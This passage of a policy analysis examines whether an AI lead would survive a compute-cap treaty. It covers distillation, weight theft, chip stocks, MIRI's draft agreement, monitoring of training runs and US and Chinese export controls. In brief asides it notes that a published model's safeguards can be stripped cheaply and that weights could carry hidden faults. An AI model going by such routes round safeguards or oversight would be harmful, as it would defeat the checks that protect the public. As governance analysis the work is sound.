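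Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used only 20 billion at the same stage of training, and Lambert acknowledges that the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model. But he considered DeepSeek's share negligible, and he argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. DeepSeek's alleged traffic has since grown about eightyfold, which weakens his judgement about its share more than his argument about reinforcement learning.

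Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other companies' models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason without that starting point, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American ones do, and Beren thinks they copy models mainly because it is cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access to the models they copy would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large ones with plenty of their own data.

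Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling chips to China, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on copying. Lambert and Beren build models with the technique that the US government wants to restrict. Still, the sceptics explain where in training the copied answers help, while the agencies mostly count them. Distillation probably gives Chinese developers a quick start in skills where American models are well ahead. Without it, they would probably fall further behind but remain competitive.

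An experiment could replace this guess with a number. A developer would take two copies of the same partly trained model. One would learn from a frontier model's answers, and the other from solutions by human experts or from its own successful attempts. Both would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning and sit the same private tests. The result converts into time:

months saved = difference in score ÷ the follower's usual improvement per month.

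On Epoch AI's index, an average gap of 8 points in early 2026 corresponded to a lag of four to six months. If the distilled model scored 4 points higher, distillation would be equal to a gain of two or three months. The developer would have to repeat the test for different skills and different stronger models, because the effect varies so much. It would also struggle to keep AI-written text out of the second copy's training data, since the internet is now full of it.

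Anthropic's defences provide a rougher test at no extra cost. If copying matters a great deal, Chinese models that started training after the defences took effect should fall further behind, especially in the skills Claude is best at. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three weeks after the October announcement, which is too soon to show whether this is happening.

### Distillation under a compute cap

Distillation weakens the premise that a follower has no other way to reach the leader's capability. The stronger model answers questions through inference, which a cap on training does not restrict. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of copied answers (the top of Lambert's range) would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the draft treaty's limit.

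How much distillation helps a follower depends on the level of the cap. If negotiators set it near the size of the leader's largest training runs, a follower could come close to the leader's models with much smaller runs, under the cap. If they set it at 10²⁴ FLOP and let owners keep their larger models, distillation alone would not be enough. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 65 times that much compute. A follower that needed only a fifth of GPT-5's compute would still need about 13 times the cap, and better training methods would have to make up the difference.

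A cap would give the follower more time, though. Copied answers, like stolen weights, would go out of date more slowly, and the follower could keep querying the leader's best model for years. Copying alone would rarely take the follower past the leader, but it would keep narrowing the gap.

The leader's companies can close this route by refusing to sell access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, and Epoch AI lists such restrictions among the things that could stop followers from keeping up. They are expensive for a company that earns its money by selling answers, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer would give up its API. Even if all of them did, followers would keep the answers they had already saved and could still learn from open-weight models.

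## What a copied model does not carry

A follower that steals, downloads or imitates a model has one finished model. The leader also has the chips to run far more copies of it, the people who made it, their records of what failed, and often a better model already in testing. Someone could therefore accept the arguments about theft and distillation and still doubt that AI leads are fragile, because the copied file may be the smallest part of the lead. Much of this objection is right, but a cap on training affects some parts of the lead much more than others.

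### Chips

By the rule of thumb for inference compute, a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could generate 2,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion weights, though real systems are slower. At that rate, a state with a million such chips could run 40 million copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, while a state with the same file and 100,000 chips could run 4 million.

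The number of chips also limits how long each copy can work on a problem. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they write more before they answer. A follower with a tenth of the chips can solve a tenth as many problems with the same effort on each, or attempt the same number with a tenth of the effort. This matters a great deal to a government that wants to search all its country's software for flaws, or to an economy in which every company uses AI workers, but it hardly matters to a spy agency that wants to break into one network, since a full run of AISI's simulated attack cost less than $100.

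The United States has far more chips than China. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), except for the spending figures, which come from Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?*:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
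| Share of leading AI chips owned at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Computing power of the AI chips each country's main maker produces in 2026 | 100 (Nvidia) | under 4 (Huawei) |
| Technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure since 2022 | over $865 billion | about $67 billion |

The spending figure probably understates China's effort, because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build data centres there. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts the median at roughly a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a total equal to about two million H100s.

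At that time OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and five leading American developers together were using about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and the smuggling estimate doesn't count those rented chips.

The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued at its usual rate. Huawei cannot easily make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it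 can't get foreign memory chips.

Money is also a problem for Chinese developers. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

But the American advantage in chips, which no spy can copy, depends on export policy, and the American government could sell much of it in one year. In the think tank's projection, selling China advanced Nvidia chips would reduce the advantage to about twofold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

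### Chips compared with fissile material

Chips are the part of an AI lead that most resembles fissile material. Libya's warhead design was nearly useless without that material. Chips can't be sent over a network, and only a few factories can make the best ones.

The comparison is weaker on quantity. A state with slightly too little plutonium for a bomb cannot build one. A shortage of chips limits how much a state can do with a copied model, but it would rarely stop a large state from using one. About 45 chips can hold a model with 1.8 trillion weights, and China has the equivalent of around two million.

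Chips also go out of date, while plutonium remains usable for decades. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same money buys about 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. The leader has to keep buying chips to stay ahead, and a follower that starts spending later gets more for its money.

A cap on the training compute of any one model would not change either country's stock of chips. If anything, it would free more of the leader's chips to run models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve customers and half for research, including training. If it could no longer use its largest data centres for ever larger training runs, it could use them to run more copies of the models it already had.

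### Records of experiments

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of training without a record of what the developer tried first, which ideas failed, or how the developer chose and cleaned the training data. The thief can work out the model's general design from the file, but not the reasons for it.

Discovering those reasons takes a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went into experiments, rather than final training runs or answering customers. A thief who took only the finished weights would not get most of what that computing power had produced.

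Developers use records of past runs much as weapons scientists use nuclear test data. They try out a new method in small training runs and have to predict whether it will still help in a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to get the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. A developer that had seen only the smaller runs would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage in the larger ones.

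A compute cap would make records of the largest training runs irreplaceable. Nobody could lawfully repeat a run above the cap, so only developers that had finished such runs before the cap took effect would know what happens at that size. A test ban likewise makes measurements of past nuclear explosions irreplaceable.

Anthropic treats such records as valuable. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable because METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, although a company might also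 cut material because it is embarrassing.

Old records would still be less useful under a compute cap than under a test ban. A nuclear state needs its test data to judge warheads that change as they age. Weights don't age, so the owner of a model needs no records to keep it working. Records of runs above the cap would help mainly if the cap ended, because the leader could then return to large runs with fewer expensive mistakes. A follower could also lawfully run experiments below the cap and build up its own records, whereas India could not lawfully set off even small test explosions under a treaty that banned them all.

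### Skilled people

Nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs about five years to become useful. AI researchers seem to learn from competitors much faster. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. As with the hydrogen bomb, knowing that something works makes it easier to justify the effort. Cloutier and colleagues see the same pattern in each era of language models, where one laboratory jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did.

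Even a company that knew exactly how a competitor had built its newest model would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the competitor would keep improving its models in the meantime. Copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

The best-funded companies can also hire the people who know the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. But researchers also take what they know from the leading companies to smaller ones. Epoch AI concludes that competitors with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference by copying or by inventing better methods,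 but says its evidence is limited.

### The next model

The leader may also have a better model that outsiders have never seen. This matters more if the leader's progress is speeding up, because the same lag in months then means a larger gap in ability. If the leader's models start to improve twice as fast, a four-month lag covers what used to be eight months of progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal results for released and unreleased models, along with data on staff and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain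 it.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4-fold when METR included models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, which may not resemble most work.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing even a twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. That is hard to believe once the unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Comparisons of public American and Chinese models could therefore show a steady gap while the gap between the laboratories was growing.

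Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this process will favour whoever has the most chips, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to better methods, and AI systems will increasingly do the research themselves. It says that stricter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Supporters of the nuclear test ban used the same phrase about American weapons. Anthropic would profit from these measures, but its claim that more chips lead to better methods is plausible, and METR's findings support it.

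Ten times as many AI researchers may not make ten times as many discoveries. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a report arguing that progress may depend on how well developers can divide work among millions of AI researchers and combine the results. If this is hard, a large advantage in chips would produce a smaller advantage in research.

A stolen model can also do research for the thief, which a stolen warhead design can't. It can write code, plan experiments and check the results. If AI explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic, a follower that copied Anthropic's best model would get some of the same help, though less if it had fewer chips.

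### Who gains when methods improve

Better training methods help everyone who trains models, but not in the same way. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
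- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can go further than before.

Suppose the leader trains its best model with ten units of compute and a follower trains its own with one. If methods improve threefold each year, then after one year the follower's unit does the work of three old ones, and the leader's ten do the work of thirty. After about 2.1 years, the follower reaches the level at which the leader started, but by then the leader's compute does the work of a hundred old units, so the follower is still 2.1 years behind.

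This is why an ability can spread widely without shrinking the lead. Pilz and colleagues describe exceptions. Programs that read handwritten digits were already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s, so extra compute could add very little and smaller developers could catch up. In other fields, a small advantage is enough to win. In automated share trading, for example, the fastest trader takes the profit. Military uses of AI probably include some of both kinds.

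Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets better methods at the same time, then drop that assumption. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy widens the leader's advantage, because the leader can use new methods before its competitors work them out.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies that methods improve three- to tenfold a year. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by three to ten months on public measurements. Chinese developers seem to do better than one would expect from their chips alone. Distillation and copied methods probably explain some of this, and the countries' largest training runs may also differ by less than their total stocks of chips do.

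### A worked example

A compute cap weakens the performance effect. The leader may no longer apply better methods to ever larger training runs, while the follower can keep improving its models up to the cap. A simple calculation shows how long the leader's old advantage would last, on these assumptions:

- When the cap takes effect, the leader has a model trained with ten times the permitted compute. It may keep running this model but not train it further.
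- Both states may train new models up to the cap, and the follower does so.
- A model's ability depends only on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.
- Both states use the same methods, which improve by a factor of *g* every year.
- The follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, but still enough for a training run at the cap.

The follower catches up when better methods have made up for the tenfold difference in compute, which takes *t* years:

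*g*^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to match the leader's old model | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | A slow case, below the published ranges used here |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | A common cautious estimate |
| 10-fold | 1 year | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 50-fold | 7 months | High end of Epoch AI's range |

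Epoch AI published its guess in February 2026, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, but it bases this on the falling cost of running open models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

Some estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, which is close to the quantity needed for the example. Its two calculations give 16-fold and 60-fold a year, and its author expects about 20-fold, a rate that would let the follower catch up in about nine months.

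Progress under a cap would probably be slower than these measurements suggest, because researchers made them while training runs were growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the improvement over ten years at 22,000-fold, but in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been as little as 20-fold. Under a cap, developers would keep the gains they already had at the permitted size but couldn't get more by scaling up, so further progress might have to wait for rare new designs.

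That finding relies on small experiments, run at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. Progress of two- to threefold a year seems a reasonable guess under a cap. At that rate, the follower would take two to three years to match the leader's old model.

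The wait is longer if the cap is further below the leader's best model. GPT-5 took an estimated 65 times the compute that the draft treaty allows. With a threefold improvement each year, a follower would need 3.8 years to match GPT-5, and with a 1.5-fold improvement it would need more than ten.

A follower that steals the leader's weights immediately has an equally capable model, though with a tenth of the chips it can run only a tenth as many copies. The theft saves more time when methods improve slowly. It saves 2.1 years of waiting if they improve threefold a year, and 5.7 years if they improve 1.5-fold.

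The least realistic assumption is that both states use the same methods. Suppose the leader's records and staff let it get the same result with a third of the compute the follower needs, and that both sides' methods become three times as efficient each year. The leader still needs 2.1 years to train a model at the cap that overtakes its old one, because better methods have to make up for the tenfold difference in compute. The follower has to make up for a thirtyfold difference, which takes 3.1 years. It then stays one year behind for as long as the leader keeps its advantage in methods.

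A theft on the first day would make the two states' best models equal for only 2.1 years. After that the leader would pull ahead again using methods that the stolen file doesn't contain. The follower could shorten the lag by hiring the leader's researchers, stealing their records or using the stolen model to improve its own methods.

The leader could also use its larger stock of chips to speed up its research. If the leader's methods became four times as efficient each year and the follower's three times, the follower would need 4.2 times as much compute to get the same result after five years. This would be true even if their methods were equally efficient at the start. A cap that limited only the size of training runs would allow the gap to keep growing.

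## What it would take to stop the copying

A cap that limits only the size of training runs doesn't stop the leader from improving its methods, or the follower from stealing, downloading or imitating the leader's models. Governments could add rules on research, chips, releases and access to finished models. Each would change how long the lead lasts, sometimes in a surprising direction. A ban on AI research, for example, would preserve an existing lead for much longer than the cap alone and give the follower more reason to steal the leader's models.

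### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, published a draft of such an agreement in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

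| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in advance |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. It could use only techniques from an approved list. An inspector from each power would be at the site, and either could refuse permission.

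To make cheating hard, the draft also requires owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in declared buildings. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so small undeclared clusters would be little use for banned training.

MIRI's draft treaty lets owners keep running existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while another draft with the same limit bans possession of any model above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so the researchers concluded that nobody could stop people from using them. They think inspectors could still prevent large modifications, so MIRI's draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-5, that is about 0.15%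 of the compute used in the original run, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

The researchers admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is true of the lead American developers would have gone on to build, but the United States would keep the models it had already trained and the chips to run them, while China could no longer lawfully train anything as large. The first premise of the freeze argument would therefore hold.

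The draft also depends on governments acting early. Scher and colleagues write that controls on training are no longer enough once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run or can do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to restrict inference too, which would require more invasive inspections. In October 2026, METR found that AI was responsible for most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close or already past.

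### A research ban makes theft more valuable

Scher and colleagues argue that if training methods kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. The researchers therefore want to ban most research that makes general AI models more capable, though they call this a regrettable necessity.

The ban would also close the follower's main lawful way of catching up. In the earlier example of a leader whose best model took ten times the permitted compute, the follower's wait would grow as follows:

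| What the agreement stops | Yearly improvement | Time for the follower to match the leader's old model |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Large runs and most research | 1.2-fold | 12.6 years |
| Large runs and all research | None | Never, while the agreement lasts |

A follower that stole the model would not have to wait. Banning research without also securing the weights would therefore greatly increase the reward for stealing them.

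The American lead in methods would shrink, though. Without new research, American developers could not keep discovering techniques that Chinese developers lack, and Chinese inspectors would see the code for every American run above 10²² FLOP. The remaining gap would mostly be in the old models and in chips.

Probably no one could fully enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, and note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar technique in the code for a training run. But interviews and whistleblowers only work if people know about the secret project, and if AI systems do a growing share of the research, such a project will need fewer people who could reveal it.

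### Distillation and theft under the draft

MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights as training, so its limits cover distillation. But those limits still leave plenty of room for someone to copy a model this way.

Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion weights for each token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, its owner could train it on about 40 billion tokens of another model's answers before reaching 10²² FLOP and having to report the run. That is about ten times what Epoch AI thinks distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes. With the inspectors' approval, the owner could go up to 10²³ FLOP, or about 400 billion tokens.

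Inspectors could do more against distillation than the compute limits. They would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and an American inspector who found millions of Claude's answers in it could refuse permission. The agreement's technical body could also leave distillation off its approved list. A copier could avoid both by keeping each run small, but would then learn less from each one.

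Using a stolen model would be even harder to detect. The draft's inspectors would first try to determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and a stolen model would count as an existing one. A state could also run it on chips it never had to declare. A model with 1.8 trillion weights, compressed fourfold, would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s.

The inspections would also create new opportunities for theft. A developer would have to give the technical body copies of a model during training and after it was finished, whenever the body asked. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data off the site, and the body would have to maintain strong security, but Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Models trained after the agreement would be smaller than the leader's best, so losing one would do less damage. The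 code and data might be worth more, because they would reveal how the leader works.

### Detecting a run before someone copies the result

A more modest agreement would have the United States and China declare large training runs without limiting them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a version in which each country must announce any run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips. The aim would be to warn each side of what the other is about to build.

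Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, stresses that monitors need early warning. If they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, they have "information, not a warning".

Enforcers might have little time to act. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 29 days with 10,000 chips, or about three with 100,000. Copying the 3.6-terabyte model file over a 25-gigabit connection then takes 19 minutes, after which destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model.

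Seismometers also detect a nuclear test only after it has happened, but that is usually soon enough. A finished AI model is ready to use, while a state that has tested a bomb still has to build warheads and missiles. That work takes years, and satellites can partly follow it.

Daley therefore wants chips to report on a training run while it is under way, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides agree on in advance, such as suspending access to each other's markets. These measures could stop a run before it finished, but they could not recover a model that someone had already moved.

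Monitoring also gives information away. Even summary reports on chip use could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments or where it is short of hardware, and better AI analysis would extract more from the same reports. Daley wants systems that prove compliance while revealing almost nothing else, but he says that whether they would hold up against a state is conjecture. A country that fears spying will offer less access, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying and more likely to demand further inspections.

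The nuclear powers faced the same problem in 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Negotiators of a compute cap may likewise leave out research, because it is much harder to inspect than a data centre. The follower could then still use research to catch up lawfully.

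### American controls

Without any agreement, the American government has tried to control who gets its companies' models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, said the rule was meant to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting foreign buyers get them if they accepted safety and security conditions. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but did not restrict open-weight models.

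Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) quotes a senior official who put the American lead over China at 6 to 18 months and said that "every minute counts". Some advocacy groups wanted the export controls to cover open models too. The Trump administration dropped them in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Licences restrain companies that ask for permission, and American developers of closed models had little wish to send their weights to China. The rule's security conditions would therefore probably have mattered more than the licences, because they might have made theft harder at data centres abroad.

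The American government went much further on 12 June 2026. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide until 1 July.

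This order treated the use of a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export, so it affected distillation as well as the transfer of weights. It also showed that a government can withdraw a closed model from the whole world almost at once. But American customers lost the two models along with everyone else, and the order covered only those two. Anthropic's figures for copying by Alibaba and Moonshot run from May to July, so the nineteen days evidently did not end the copying.

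American export controls do not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights. The government could instead forbid American companies to host Chinese models or build products on them. The security argument for a ban is that some of these models have weak safeguards and a developer could have hidden faults in the weights. But a ban would hurt American software developers, who use Chinese models heavily. China, and any criminal who had downloaded a model, would also keep their copies. A ban would help preserve the American lead mainly by reducing the income and attention Chinese companies get from their releases.

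### China's Announcement No. 48

China began considering controls of its own in 2026. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarises a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The officials also said they could make stealing or leaking Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

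On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

The draft would forbid the export of models trained on what China classes as core data. Models trained on "important data", a lower category, would need a licence whatever their size. For other large models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗, lists three conditions, any one of which is enough to require a licence:

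- Training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The model has at least two trillion weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The magazine also checked several Chinese models against these conditions. Its reading is not an official finding:

| Model | Condition it meets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | More than two trillion weights | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than two trillion weights | Published version exempt |
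| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Global top ten, with 1.6 trillion weights | Exempt, because DeepSeek published the full weights |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than two trillion weights | Not exempt, because the model is closed |

The compute condition probably applies to few Chinese models so far, if any. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and even its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below it. MIRI's draft would ban training at a hundredth of that threshold, but MIRI wants to prevent models from existing, while the Chinese ministries want to know which ones leave the country.

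A developer could avoid the size condition by training a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The ranking condition is harder to avoid, and it adjusts as models improve, because an old model drops out of the top ten when newer ones overtake it. But the ranking depends on who does it and which tests they use.

### Exemptions and registration

The Chinese rules do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as a company files, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xinhua, 2026).

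The spokesperson also said that serving foreign customers through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting technology. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, although companies that used their own foreign cloud servers could also get automatic licences.

These rules mainly cover sales of unpublished technology, so they would do little about distillation or publication. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports Chinese analysts' view that China now exports technology as well as importing it and needs to keep core technologies from leaking.

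A recent example is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said that it would stay independent. If the sale had gone through, Meta would have acquired the company's people and know-how along with its product.

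One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the ministries adopt the revised list, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. The companies did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim rules did not stop a major release.

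Still, a ministry that grants licences automatically on filing today could start examining applications later. It will also learn from registrations which companies are sending what abroad. One category in the draft could cause problems for open models sooner, because it would restrict AI techniques for finding flaws in software, a task that general models such as GLM-5.3 can now do well. The effect depends largely on whether officials apply that category to general models or only to specialised tools.

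### Before and after a copy exists

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The same division applies to the other routes. Most of the effective controls come before anyone has made a copy:

| Route | Before a copy exists | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data, encryption tied to approved chips | Watermarks, if someone can examine the copy |
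| Publication | Licences, tests or waiting periods before release | Limits on chips, hosting and further training |
| Distillation | Identity checks, hidden reasoning, withdrawal of access | Inspection of training data |
| Methods and staff | Secrecy, control over company sales | Approved lists of techniques for large runs |

A mandatory waiting period would directly lengthen the lead. If every developer had to wait 90 days before publishing a model, an average lag of 114 days for open-weight models would rise to 204. But this would delay only those who depend on downloads. Chinese developers would have their own models as soon as they finished training them, so a waiting period would widen the gap between China and countries without frontier developers more than the gap between the United States and China.

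The two powers would also have to impose the rule together. If only American companies waited, users would download Chinese models, as many already do.

Once a model is published, controlling chips is the best remaining way to limit its use, but it does little against someone who needs only a few copies. The rule of thumb for inference compute implies that 16 chips sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could run about 1,500 copies of Muse Spark Open at 50 tokens a second each. Real systems would run far fewer, but even a hundred copies could do a lot of hacking.

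Hosting companies are a second chokepoint. Most businesses rent access to a model instead of buying the hardware to run one, so a government can require the large cloud companies to check their customers, keep safety filters in place or refuse to offer a particular model. A user with a private copy and enough chips would escape these rules.

Removing a published model's safeguards takes far less than 10²² FLOP, so neither inspectors nor MIRI's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training would prevent it. The limit would mainly stop developers from turning an old model into a substantially better one.

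China would have to agree to inspections of its training data or a delay in its releases, but the United States can improve the security of its laboratories and restrict access to its models without China's consent. A treaty clause against stealing weights would be almost impossible to verify, and a cap would not affect weights copied before the signing. If the American government wanted its lead to last under a cap, it would therefore have to get its laboratories to RAND's highest security levels before the cap took effect, and none of them seems to be there yet.

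## Whether a trailing power has less to fear from a cap, or something different

China would have good reason to see a compute cap as a way of keeping it behind if American laboratories kept their models secure, but less reason if the models kept spreading. Searches found no official Chinese statement for or against a cap on training, so any prediction of Beijing's reaction has to rest on what officials and scholars have said about chip controls, open models and monopoly.

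### Chinese statements on openness, control and monopoly

The fullest official account of Chinese policy is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), which Xi gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called on all countries to encourage open source and sharing, and to keep AI under human control. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

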